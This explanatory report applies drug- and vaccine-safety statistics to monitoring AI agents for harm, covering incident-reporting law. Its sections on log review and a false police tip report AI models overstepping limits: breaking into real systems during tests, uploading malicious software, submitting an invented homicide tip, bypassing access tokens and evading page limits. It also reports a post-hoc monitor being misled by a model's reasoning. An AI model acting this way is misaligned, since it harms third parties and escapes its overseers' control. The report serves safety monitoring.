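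The FDA keeps drug reports in a database long known as FAERS. It runs a separate system for vaccines, VAERS, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had taken the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, and the CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine. Spontaneous reports worked well here because the condition was rare and serious and usually appeared within two weeks of a dose, so doctors could easily suspect the vaccine.

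In the European Union, companies must send reports of serious reactions to EudraVigilance, EMA's database, within 15 days, and reports of other reactions within 90 days. National agencies share their reports with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of more than 40 million reports from over 150 countries. A reaction too rare to be noticed in any one country may show up there. Because a patient, a doctor and a company may each report the same case, analysts have to remove duplicates before they count.

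### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Operators of driverless cars have less choice about reporting. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company named in the order must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the outcome was serious enough. Reportable outcomes include a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and property damage above a threshold. Since June 2025, companies have had to report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. In 2026 NHTSA began the process of extending the order, and PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* gives 25 June as the deadline for public comments.

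The reporting rules are looser for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 change for dropping crashes that had qualified for reporting only because the car needed a tow.

Even compulsory reporting depends on what companies know. A driverless taxi sends its operator detailed data soon after a crash, while the maker of a privately owned car may hear nothing unless the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may therefore report more crashes. The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Outsiders would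 need those details to judge whether an update or a new environment had caused a run of crashes.

### Finding a pattern in the reports

Nobody can compare millions of reports by hand, so analysts use software to find combinations of products and harms that deserve a closer look. *Disproportionality analysis* searches for harms that people report more often with one product than with others in the same database. Suppose a database of complaints about AI agents holds 30,000 reports, of which 200 concern one agent.

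| | Unauthorised payments | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other agents | 300 | 29,500 | 29,800 |

Unauthorised payments make up 6 per cent of the reports about this agent and about 1 per cent of the reports about the others. Dividing the first share by the second gives the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR:

PRR = (12 / 200) / (300 / 29,800) ≈ 6

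The *reporting odds ratio*, or ROR, compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (12 × 29,500) / (188 × 300) ≈ 6.3

The two are close because payments are a small part of the reports in both rows.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) set the thresholds that many analysts still use. A combination qualifies if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a count is from what chance would predict, and chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more roughly one time in 20. If payments were as common in reports about this agent as in the whole database, the agent would have about 2.1 payment reports. It has 12, which gives a chi-squared value of about 43, so the combination easily qualifies.

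Evans and colleagues tried the thresholds on British reports about 15 new drugs and found 481 combinations that met them. About 70 per cent were already known side effects, and 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The other 17 per cent needed further investigation.

EudraVigilance also uses the PRR, but EMA describes a different rule. The lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval must be above 1, and there must again be at least three reports. The interval for this agent is about 3.4 to 10.4, so it meets this rule too.

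An analyst then reads the 12 reports. If eight come from one firm that set its spending limit wrongly, the pattern probably reflects that firm's mistake. If the reports come from 12 different firms and all describe an agent paying the same invoice twice, the analyst has good reason to raise a signal.

### When there are only a few reports

Simple ratios are unreliable when counts are small. Suppose we would expect 0.7 reports of some combination by chance and the database has three. The ratio is 4.3 and chi-squared is about 4.6, so the combination meets Evans and colleagues' thresholds. But chance alone would produce three or more reports 3.4 per cent of the time. An analyst who checked 10,000 combinations like this one would get about 340 false alarms.

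Bayesian methods reduce that number by starting from the assumption that most combinations are unremarkable and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. The Uppsala centre does this by adding a half to both the observed count, O, and the expected count, E:

shrunken ratio = (O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)

The centre reports the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which it calls the *information component*, and flags a combination if the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent range is above 1. With three reports against an expected 0.7, the ratio shrinks from 4.3 to 2.9 and the lower end is 0.7, so the combination is not flagged. A fourth report would raise the lower end to 1.1, and the combination would be flagged. For the agent with 12 reports of unauthorised payments, the ratio shrinks only from 5.8 to 4.8 and the lower end is about 2.5.

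The statistician William DuMouchel developed a related method that the FDA adopted. It uses the pattern across the whole database to estimate how strongly to shrink the ratios, much as an insurer uses the differences among its markets to estimate a credibility weight. Both methods reduce false alarms but delay detection slightly. For a harm as serious as an emptied bank account, an analyst might reasonably prefer the quicker rule and read the extra reports.

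### How often the screening is right

Lindquist and colleagues (2000) tested the Uppsala method on reports from early 1993 and checked the results against later medical reference books. The books listed 44 per cent of the reactions that the method had flagged and 15 per cent of those it had not. By that standard more than half the flags were false alarms, though some may have been real reactions that the books did not yet list.

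To measure sensitivity, researchers start with reactions that regulators eventually confirmed. Alvarez and colleagues (2010) did this with the EMA's rule and found that it would have flagged a little over half of these reactions before the usual methods did. Regulators learned of the rest at least as early from other sources, such as trials and published cases.

Candore and colleagues (2015) compared several formulas across several databases and found that the choice of formula mattered much less than the threshold analysts set. With any formula, lowering the threshold detects more real harms but also produces more false alarms. A developer building a similar system for agents should therefore spend little time choosing between the PRR and the ROR, and more time deciding how many false alarms its staff can investigate. It would also have to test its threshold without a standard list of confirmed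 agent harms.

### What distorts the counts

The most obvious weakness is that people report few harms. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. At that rate, the agent's 12 reports would represent about 200 unauthorised payments, and a harm that had happened 40 times would produce an average of 2.4 reports, below the usual minimum of three. Underreporting does not change the PRR if it is equally common for every harm and product, but it rarely is, because people are more likely to report harms that are serious, sudden or unfamiliar.

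Publicity can raise the ratio. If a news story about the agent's payments prompts 30 more customers to report old cases, the PRR rises from 6 to 18 even though the agent has not changed. Public databases of AI incidents are especially vulnerable to this because they draw largely on news coverage. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), about incidents that Anthropic itself had announced. A count from such a database partly measures which companies disclose their failures and which failures interest journalists.

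*Masking* is the opposite problem, in which many reports about one product hide a pattern in another. Suppose a second agent has a payment fault and receives 2,000 reports, 1,600 of them about payments. Payments now make up 6 per cent of the reports about agents other than the first, and the first agent's PRR falls from 6 to 1. Analysts can correct for this by removing the second agent's reports and recalculating. Reports about one fault can also mask another in the same agent. If an outage brings 1,000 complaints about the first agent, its 12 payment reports become 1 per cent of its total and its PRR again falls to about 1.

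The hardest problem to fix is that disproportionality analysis has no denominator for exposure, because it compares reports only with other reports. If one agent causes every kind of harm ten times as often as its competitors, its reports will have the same mix as theirs and every PRR will be 1. An agent can also have a PRR of 6 for unauthorised payments while making fewer of them per task than any other agent, if it has very few other faults. Analysts can therefore use the PRR to decide what to investigate, but not to judge which agent is safer.

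### Searching health records

Regulators can avoid several of these problems by searching records that exist whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. The FDA's Sentinel system does this with data from health insurers and hospital networks. Each organisation keeps its own patients' records in a common format, runs a program that the FDA sends to all of them, and returns summary results. This approach, called *active surveillance*, provides a denominator because the records show how many people took the drug and for how long.

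After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had little reason to report it. Sentinel's pilot version recorded 1.6 hospital cases of bleeding in the stomach or intestines per 100,000 days of treatment with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin. So there were probably many reports because the drug was new, not because it caused bleeding more often.

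That first comparison improved on the raw reports by accounting for how many patients took each drug, but it did not settle the question because it did not fully adjust for differences between the patients. Older and sicker patients may have been more likely to receive one of the drugs. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients made that adjustment and found that dabigatran caused about 28 per cent more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines than warfarin, but fewer strokes, brain haemorrhages and deaths.

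Sentinel also misses harms that never lead to a medical visit, and the diagnosis on an insurance claim may be wrong. Its analysts can repeat a comparison as new records arrive, provided they use a sequential test to limit false alarms.

### Reviewing an agent's logs

Agents leave better records than patients do. A log can list every page an agent opened, every form it submitted and every payment it made, so it contains both the failures and the total number of tasks. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises one result from Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million. A collection of user complaints could not provide this rate.

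Rare failures are difficult to find in logs. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in which a testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connected. Anthropic had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

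Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that those logs contain no other incidents as serious, but it depends on whether the first scan picked out the right transcripts and whether one Claude model judged others correctly.

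An automated reviewer can also miss an incident by relying on the model's own account of it. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incident. Those that could block actions in real time would have caught it, but one that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

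METR's public register, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is more encouraging. None of the agents in it effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents "if applied". But the register includes only incidents that someone found, so it cannot show how many went undetected.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, until July, the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Sampling is a good way to measure common failures but a poor way to find rare ones, because a reviewer who checks 1 per cent of the logs has a 1 per cent chance of seeing an event that happened once.

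Checking every task creates a different problem, because most flags may be false alarms. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one task in 100,000, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of harmful tasks and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In 10 million tasks, it will flag about 99 harmful tasks and 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 100 is correct, so the people who check them may start to dismiss them too quickly. Anthropic had this problem with its training tasks, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives.

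The false flags also intrude on users' privacy. In the example, staff would read the records of 10,000 tasks in which nothing had gone wrong, and those records may contain users' emails, contracts, medical letters and bank details. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered its own testing, training and internal work, so it does not show what customers would tolerate. Some customers forbid a developer to keep their data, so the developer cannot search their old logs when it learns of a new kind of failure.

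Developers could borrow Sentinel's design. Each customer would keep its own logs, run the developer's detector on them, and send back only the number of tasks and the number of suspected failures of each kind. The customer's staff would read the flagged records. The counts would lack the detail the developer needs to fix failures, so it would have to ask the customer for permission to see individual cases.

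### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. In an automated test, the model had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On a page about the murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

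Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October by their account, or 8 October by its own. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that they then found the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

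No system of spontaneous reports would have caught this. The test had no user who might have complained, and the police had no way to tell that software had written the tip. An officer who read it would probably have wasted time looking for a witness instead of reporting it to Anthropic. Unlike a patient, who usually knows which drug she took, a person harmed by an agent may never have used it. Developers could make such harms easier to report by having agents identify themselves and give a contact address in every form they submit.

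The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In others, Claude models exploited a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on the pages they could open. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, and its account of the murder tip supports that, but the company chose which logs to search and judged the severity itself. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

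### What AI developers must report

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious failures of AI systems, though one does not yet apply and another has had little practical effect so far.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
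| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a catastrophe, a death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It would almost certainly not cover an agent that sent a thousand payments to the wrong accounts.

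Article 73 covers a wider range of harm, including serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. It was due to take effect in August 2026. The EU then amended the Act, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 has no systems to cover until then, so in practice it starts on the same dates.

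Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU, and The National Law Review notes that the amendment did not delay it. The amendment also expands the role of the EU's AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports about them. Many agents are built this way.

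The false murder tip would probably not have counted under any of these laws, because it injured nobody and did little damage. Even if it had, the deadlines run from the day a developer learns of an incident, not the day it happens. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which would meet a 15-day limit but miss a 72-hour one. The 72 days before Anthropic found it would not have counted. A developer that rarely checks its logs can therefore meet every deadline while its agents' mistakes go unnoticed for months. Also requiring developers to review their logs within a fixed period would prevent this, but they would have to read more of their customers' data.

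## Monitoring continuously without too many false alarms

When a developer reviews an agent's logs every week and compares its failures with the baseline, each comparison is another chance to mistake bad luck for a real increase in harm. A *sequential test* keeps the total risk of a false alarm at a chosen level, however often the developer checks.

### How repeated checks produce false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if an analyst uses it once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how that chance grows when researchers repeat the test as results come in from a trial of two equally good treatments.

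| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level per check that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The chance of at least one false alarm is 37 per cent with 100 checks and 53 per cent with 1,000. An analyst who never stops checking is certain to get one eventually. Ten tests on entirely separate data would give a 40 per cent chance, which is higher than for ten successive checks because successive checks share most of their data.

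The remedy in the last column is to decide the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. Pocock applied it to a lymphoma trial in which 31 of 59 patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to another. The difference had a p-value of about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test. With five planned checks, the p-value had to be below 0.0158, so the result was inconclusive.

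Few researchers of the time took such precautions. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, Pocock found that 33 had examined their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Software engineers also check results repeatedly. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix, hoping to catch faults early, ran statistical tests several times during one experiment, though the tests were designed to be used only once.

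### Wald's test and the version for vaccines

The statistician Abraham Wald described the *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, in 1945. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports that manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. After each observation, the analyst calculates how much more probable the data would be if the harm had increased than if it had not.

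Suppose the baseline predicts m cases so far and c have occurred. To test whether the rate has risen by a factor R, the analyst divides the Poisson probability of c cases at the higher rate by the probability at the baseline rate. The logarithm of that ratio is

c ln(R) − (R − 1)m

In a test for a doubling of the rate, the score rises by 0.69 for each case that occurs and falls by 1 for each case the baseline predicts. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, Wald's approximate limits are 2.77 and −1.56. The analyst raises an alarm if the score reaches the upper limit, concludes that the rate has not doubled if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise keeps watching. If the baseline predicts two cases, six actual cases give a score of 2.2 and seven give 2.9, so the seventh raises the alarm.

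The weakness is that the analyst has to choose R beforehand, and the result can depend on that choice. This happened at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, where the CDC and a group of health care organisations use medical records to monitor vaccines. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that researchers there tested one new childhood vaccine for both a doubling of risk and a 20 per cent increase. The test for a doubling raised an alarm, while the test for a 20 per cent increase found no added risk.

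The opposite conflict is easy to reproduce. Suppose 180 cases occur where the baseline predicts 150. A test for a 20 per cent increase gives a score of 2.8, enough for an alarm, while a test for a doubling gives −25, far below the limit for dismissing the concern.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, removed the choice by letting the data supply R. The value that makes the observed cases most probable is c/m, and substituting it into Wald's formula gives the statistic for the *maximised* SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011:

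c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

The formula applies when c is greater than m. Otherwise the statistic is zero, because the data show no increase. For m = 2, six cases give 6 ln(3) − 4, or about 2.6, and seven give 7 ln(3.5) − 5, or about 3.8.

The analyst compares this with a critical value, which is higher for longer monitoring because there are more opportunities for a false alarm. The length of monitoring is measured by T, the total number of cases the baseline predicts by the end. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact values for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm over the whole period: 3.47 for a T of 10, 3.63 for 20 and 3.82 for 50. Seven cases would therefore raise an alarm in a programme planned to run to 20 expected cases, but would fall just short in one planned to run to 50.

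Continuous checking requires a few extra cases before each alarm. The table compares MaxSPRT (T = 20) with an ordinary one-time test.

| Cases the baseline predicts so far | Cases needed in a single test | Cases needed with MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 29 | 34 |

In return, the test detects large increases very early. Suppose clerks send one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account and an agent does so ten times as often. A developer who waits for 100,000 payments before testing will have about 100 misdirected payments by then. MaxSPRT with the same T of 20 raises the alarm after 2,800 payments on average, when the baseline predicts 0.28 errors and the agent has misdirected about three payments. Detecting a doubling takes about 70,000 payments on average, and the test misses it 8 per cent of the time.

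MaxSPRT can also raise an alarm after a single case, if that case comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that ignoring these early alarms improves the test, because the threshold for later ones can then be lower. With a T of 20, requiring at least six cases raises the power to detect a doubling from 92 to 95 per cent and slightly shortens the average wait. They suggest a minimum of three to six cases for most purposes, with four as a single default.

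### Seizures after a combined vaccine

Two slow responses to harm led American agencies to look for faster methods. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, and Davis notes that some researchers think its heart risks were visible up to four years earlier. More than 500,000 infants had received the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield before its maker withdrew it. When the Datalink team replayed its old records week by week, the new method detected the link between RotaShield and bowel obstruction fairly easily.

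Its best-known success with a new product involved MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). The FDA licensed it in 2005, and in 2006 the CDC's vaccine advisers said they preferred it to separate injections. Trials had shown more fevers with the combined vaccine, but nobody knew whether it also caused more febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever).

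*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Datalink detected the risk. Seven health care organisations supplied data on children aged 12 to 23 months. Every week, the researchers counted seizures in the 42 days after vaccination and used MaxSPRT to compare the total with the number expected based on children who received the older measles vaccine between 2000 and 2006. They also monitored five other outcomes, including allergic reactions and arthritis.

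The alarm came after about 43,000 doses between February 2006 and August 2007. The team then checked it with several other methods. Analysts who did not know which vaccine each child had received read the medical charts and confirmed that 94 per cent of the recorded seizures were real and 87 per cent were febrile. The researchers also compared 83,107 children who had the combined vaccine with 376,354 who had separate injections on the same day. The risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 times as high with the combined vaccine (95 per cent interval 1.43 to 2.73). That meant one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses.

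At that rate, the 43,000 doses in the data that triggered the alarm caused about 19 extra seizures. The team reported its early findings in February 2008 to the advisers, who withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine.

The 42-day window probably delayed the alarm. Almost all the extra seizures occurred in days 7 to 10, so a 42-day count mixed them with many ordinary ones. In an analysis limited to recent years, the relative risk was 2.46 for those four days but only 1.44 for the whole period. Similarly, if a new version of an agent fails mainly in its first few tasks for each customer, counting failures across all its tasks will hide much of the increase.

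### Why most of the alarms were false

Over three years, the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each and had ten alarms. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) report in *Active surveillance for adverse events* that only one alarm led to a change in national policy, and that the other nine proved false when the team investigated.

Chance cannot easily explain so many false alarms. Monitoring five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each takes 25 to 35 tests, and with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm per test, chance would produce one or two. Yih and colleagues list other causes, including imprecise background rates, changes over time in how doctors recorded illnesses, errors in the records and unsuitable comparison groups.

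Davis gives an example from the project's early tests of the method. Researchers compared an old whooping cough vaccine with a newer one that earlier studies had found less likely to cause seizures. At first the newer vaccine seemed to carry the higher risk. Health plans had become better at recording seizures over the same years in which doctors switched vaccines, which was enough to reverse the result. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

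MaxSPRT gives no protection against such errors because it treats the baseline as exactly known. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, the test detects a 50 per cent increase 80 per cent of the time when T is 50. If a developer's baseline is a third too low, a harmless agent will appear to have that increase, so the developer will get a false alarm 80 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

Cases later found to have been flagged by mistake cause a similar problem, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* addresses by adjusting the critical values. For example, if two bad payments were expected, an agent's monitor might raise an alarm after flagging seven. If a clerk then found that one of the seven was correct, the remaining six would not have been enough to trigger the alarm.

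MaxSPRT also did well in a fairer test, on drugs. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) describes a study that applied it to six years of records from about eight million people. The study detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two allergy medicines used as harmless controls.

Weekly monitoring can also provide quick evidence about a safety concern raised elsewhere. Soon after doctors began using a new meningitis vaccine, Menactra, in 2005, a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome were reported. The Datalink was already monitoring the vaccine and found no increase in the syndrome, and Davis credits its weekly reports with helping vaccination to continue. But relatively few people had received the vaccine by then, so the agencies still needed a much larger study.

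### Planned checks

Many organisations cannot check after every case because their data arrive in batches. They can use a *group-sequential* design, which fixes a schedule of checks and divides the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm among them. *Sequential Testing Working Group Report* (Cook, Tiwari and colleagues, 2011) compares several such designs for the FDA.

Analysts can spread the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm across several checks. One common plan, named after Pocock, uses 1.8 percentage points of it by a quarter of the way through and 3.1 by halfway. Another, named after O'Brien and Fleming, uses only 0.01 and 0.6 by the same points. The O'Brien-Fleming plan suits trials of whether a treatment works, where researchers want to avoid stopping early on thin evidence. It also adds little to the maximum sample size. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* describes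 simulations in which one extra check raised the maximum from 500 to at most 519 per group. Safety monitors more often choose a Pocock-like plan because it makes it easier to raise an alarm early.

Cook and colleagues warn that the usual formulas for these thresholds become unreliable when events are rare and checks are frequent. An agent's worst failures are rare, and continuous monitoring checks for them often, so a developer should calculate the thresholds exactly, as Kulldorff and Silva did, or estimate them by simulation.

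### Confidence sequences and canary releases

A developer often wants to know how much worse a new version is, not just whether it is worse. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is reliable only if the developer decides in advance when to calculate it. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each check, with at least a 95 per cent probability that they all contain the true value. The developer can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason without losing that guarantee.

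A crude one is easy to build. Give the interval at check k an error risk of

0.05 × 6 / (π²k²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total risk never exceeds 5 per cent, however many checks are made. The first interval has a risk of 3 per cent and the tenth has 0.03 per cent, so the tenth is about 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary interval. If the developer had committed to exactly ten checks, Pocock's level would have made the tenth interval only 1.3 times as wide. More efficient confidence sequences exist, but a method that allows stopping at any time always loses some precision.

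Netflix uses confidence sequences for canary releases. It assigns a small share of users at random to the new version and a similar group to a copy of the old one, so busy evenings and network faults affect both groups. This largely avoids the outdated baselines that misled the vaccine researchers. If the new version is clearly worse, engineers withdraw it at once.

Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of results, not just the averages. Netflix measures how long a film takes to start after a user presses play. A new version might leave the average unchanged while making a few users wait far longer, and those users are the most likely to cancel. Similarly, an agent's average payment error could stay at a few dollars while its largest errors grow from hundreds of dollars to thousands.

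If two versions are equally good, a test that stops only when it finds a difference will usually run forever. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a rule that ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides similar methods for counts of events such as errors and failed sign-ins, which are closer to what a developer would count for an agent.

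A canary release finds rare failures slowly because it gets little traffic. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, the old version fails badly in one task in 10,000, and the new version gets 1 per cent of the tasks. If the new version failed at the same rate, it would have one bad failure every ten days on average. With MaxSPRT and a T of 20, a version that fails ten times as often would raise an alarm in about three days on average. A version that fails twice as often would take about 70 days, and by then the developer may have replaced it.

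### When an agent proposes its own updates

Some agents now change their own instructions, stored memories or tools in response to experience. If an agent proposes 20 useless updates and the developer tests each at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look like an improvement. Checking each update repeatedly at that level raises the chance further.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing updates that an agent generates for itself. The developer freezes each update and tests it on fresh tasks that the agent could not have used to design it. Each new update gets a smaller share of a fixed error budget, proportional to 1/k² for the kth update, and a rejection does not reset the count. An update that passes goes to a canary release, during which the agent may not alter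 itself. Lonkar warns developers not to check an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly during the canary release as if it were a confidence sequence.

The procedure also corrects for automated graders that are biased towards the new version. In a simulation with a strongly biased grader, a method without that correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while Lonkar's procedure accepted none. But its caution also led it to reject a third of the good updates when each update was tested on 5,000 tasks. The simulation used invented data, and nobody has yet shown how the procedure performs with a real agent.

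### The harm that accrues before a halt

Harm continues while a developer gathers evidence and decides what to do. If r is the rate of harm per task and n is the number of tasks a day, the harm before the agent stops is

H = r × n × (days to notice + days to decide + days to roll back)

At one harm per 100,000 tasks and 100,000 tasks a day, a 60-day delay results in 60 harms. If the daily number of tasks doubles every 30 days, the same delay results in about 130. For a harm that also occurs without the agent, r should be the increase over the baseline rate.

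Noticing a problem takes time because enough failures have to occur to stand out from chance, and reports of them have to reach someone who counts them. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and no statistical method could have helped before someone examined the log. Even a developer that reads every log may have to wait for customers to discover a mistake, since a business customer might not notice a misdirected payment until it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month.

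Faster reporting can therefore prevent far more harm than better statistics. Suppose the baseline is one harm per 100,000 tasks and a new version doubles it. At 100,000 tasks a day, the new version causes one extra harm a day. The basic MaxSPRT with a T of 20 takes about 7.0 days on average to raise an alarm, not counting the reporting delay. Requiring at least six cases before an alarm, one of Kulldorff and Silva's improvements, cuts that to 6.6 days and prevents about 0.4 extra harms. Cutting the reporting delay from 30 days to three prevents 27 extra harms.

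At 1,000 tasks a day, however, the better test prevents more harms than faster reporting. It now saves 39 days, because one case is expected every 100 days, but it still prevents about 0.4 harms, compared with 0.27 for faster reporting. The better test prevents the same number of harms at any volume, while faster reporting prevents more as volume grows. In this example, faster reporting prevents more than the better test above about 1,400 tasks a day.

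A test's power matters more when a missed increase would never be detected, because the harm would then continue indefinitely. With a T of 20, MaxSPRT detects a 50 per cent increase only 45 per cent of the time, and with a T of 100 it does so 98 per cent of the time. Kulldorff and Silva point out that extending surveillance takes few extra resources once the system is running. A developer with a busy agent should usually plan for a long period of monitoring and put most of its effort into getting the data sooner.

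Some harms, such as emptying a customer's bank account on a stranger's instructions, are serious enough that the developer does not need a statistical test or a second case before stopping the agent. The response time then depends only on how quickly the developer finds the first case and stops the agent. An agent that could cause such harm within its first few tasks may do so before any monitor reacts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) concludes from recorded agent runs that short deployments also need limits on what the agent can access.

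## Deciding to halt, narrow or resume

An alarm usually comes before anyone knows what caused the harm. Someone then has to decide whether people should keep using the system during the investigation, and there are several options between continuing as normal and shutting it down.

### Pauses, restrictions, recalls and withdrawals

A *pause* temporarily stops all use so that investigators can study a harm. A *restriction* lets use continue under tighter limits, such as no freeways. A *withdrawal* ends use, with no plan to bring the product back. A *recall* is a formal commitment to fix a defect. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and fix it. For a driverless car the fix is usually a software update, so a recalled car may stay in service throughout.

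One fault can lead to several of these decisions. Waymo recalled its cars in spring 2026 because they might drive onto flooded roads. It had no permanent fix, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Every affected car had this interim update by 20 April, according to NHTSA. A month later, flooding contributed to Waymo's decision to pause its whole Atlanta service.

The developer of an AI agent has the same choices. It can restrict the agent by revoking its permission to make payments, pause it by switching it off for every customer, or carry out the equivalent of a recall by sending every customer a corrected version.

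The amount of evidence that prompted action has varied widely, and so has the delay.

| Case | Evidence that prompted action | First action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield vaccine, 1999 | 15 reports after about 1.5 million doses | Pause | 10 months from approval |
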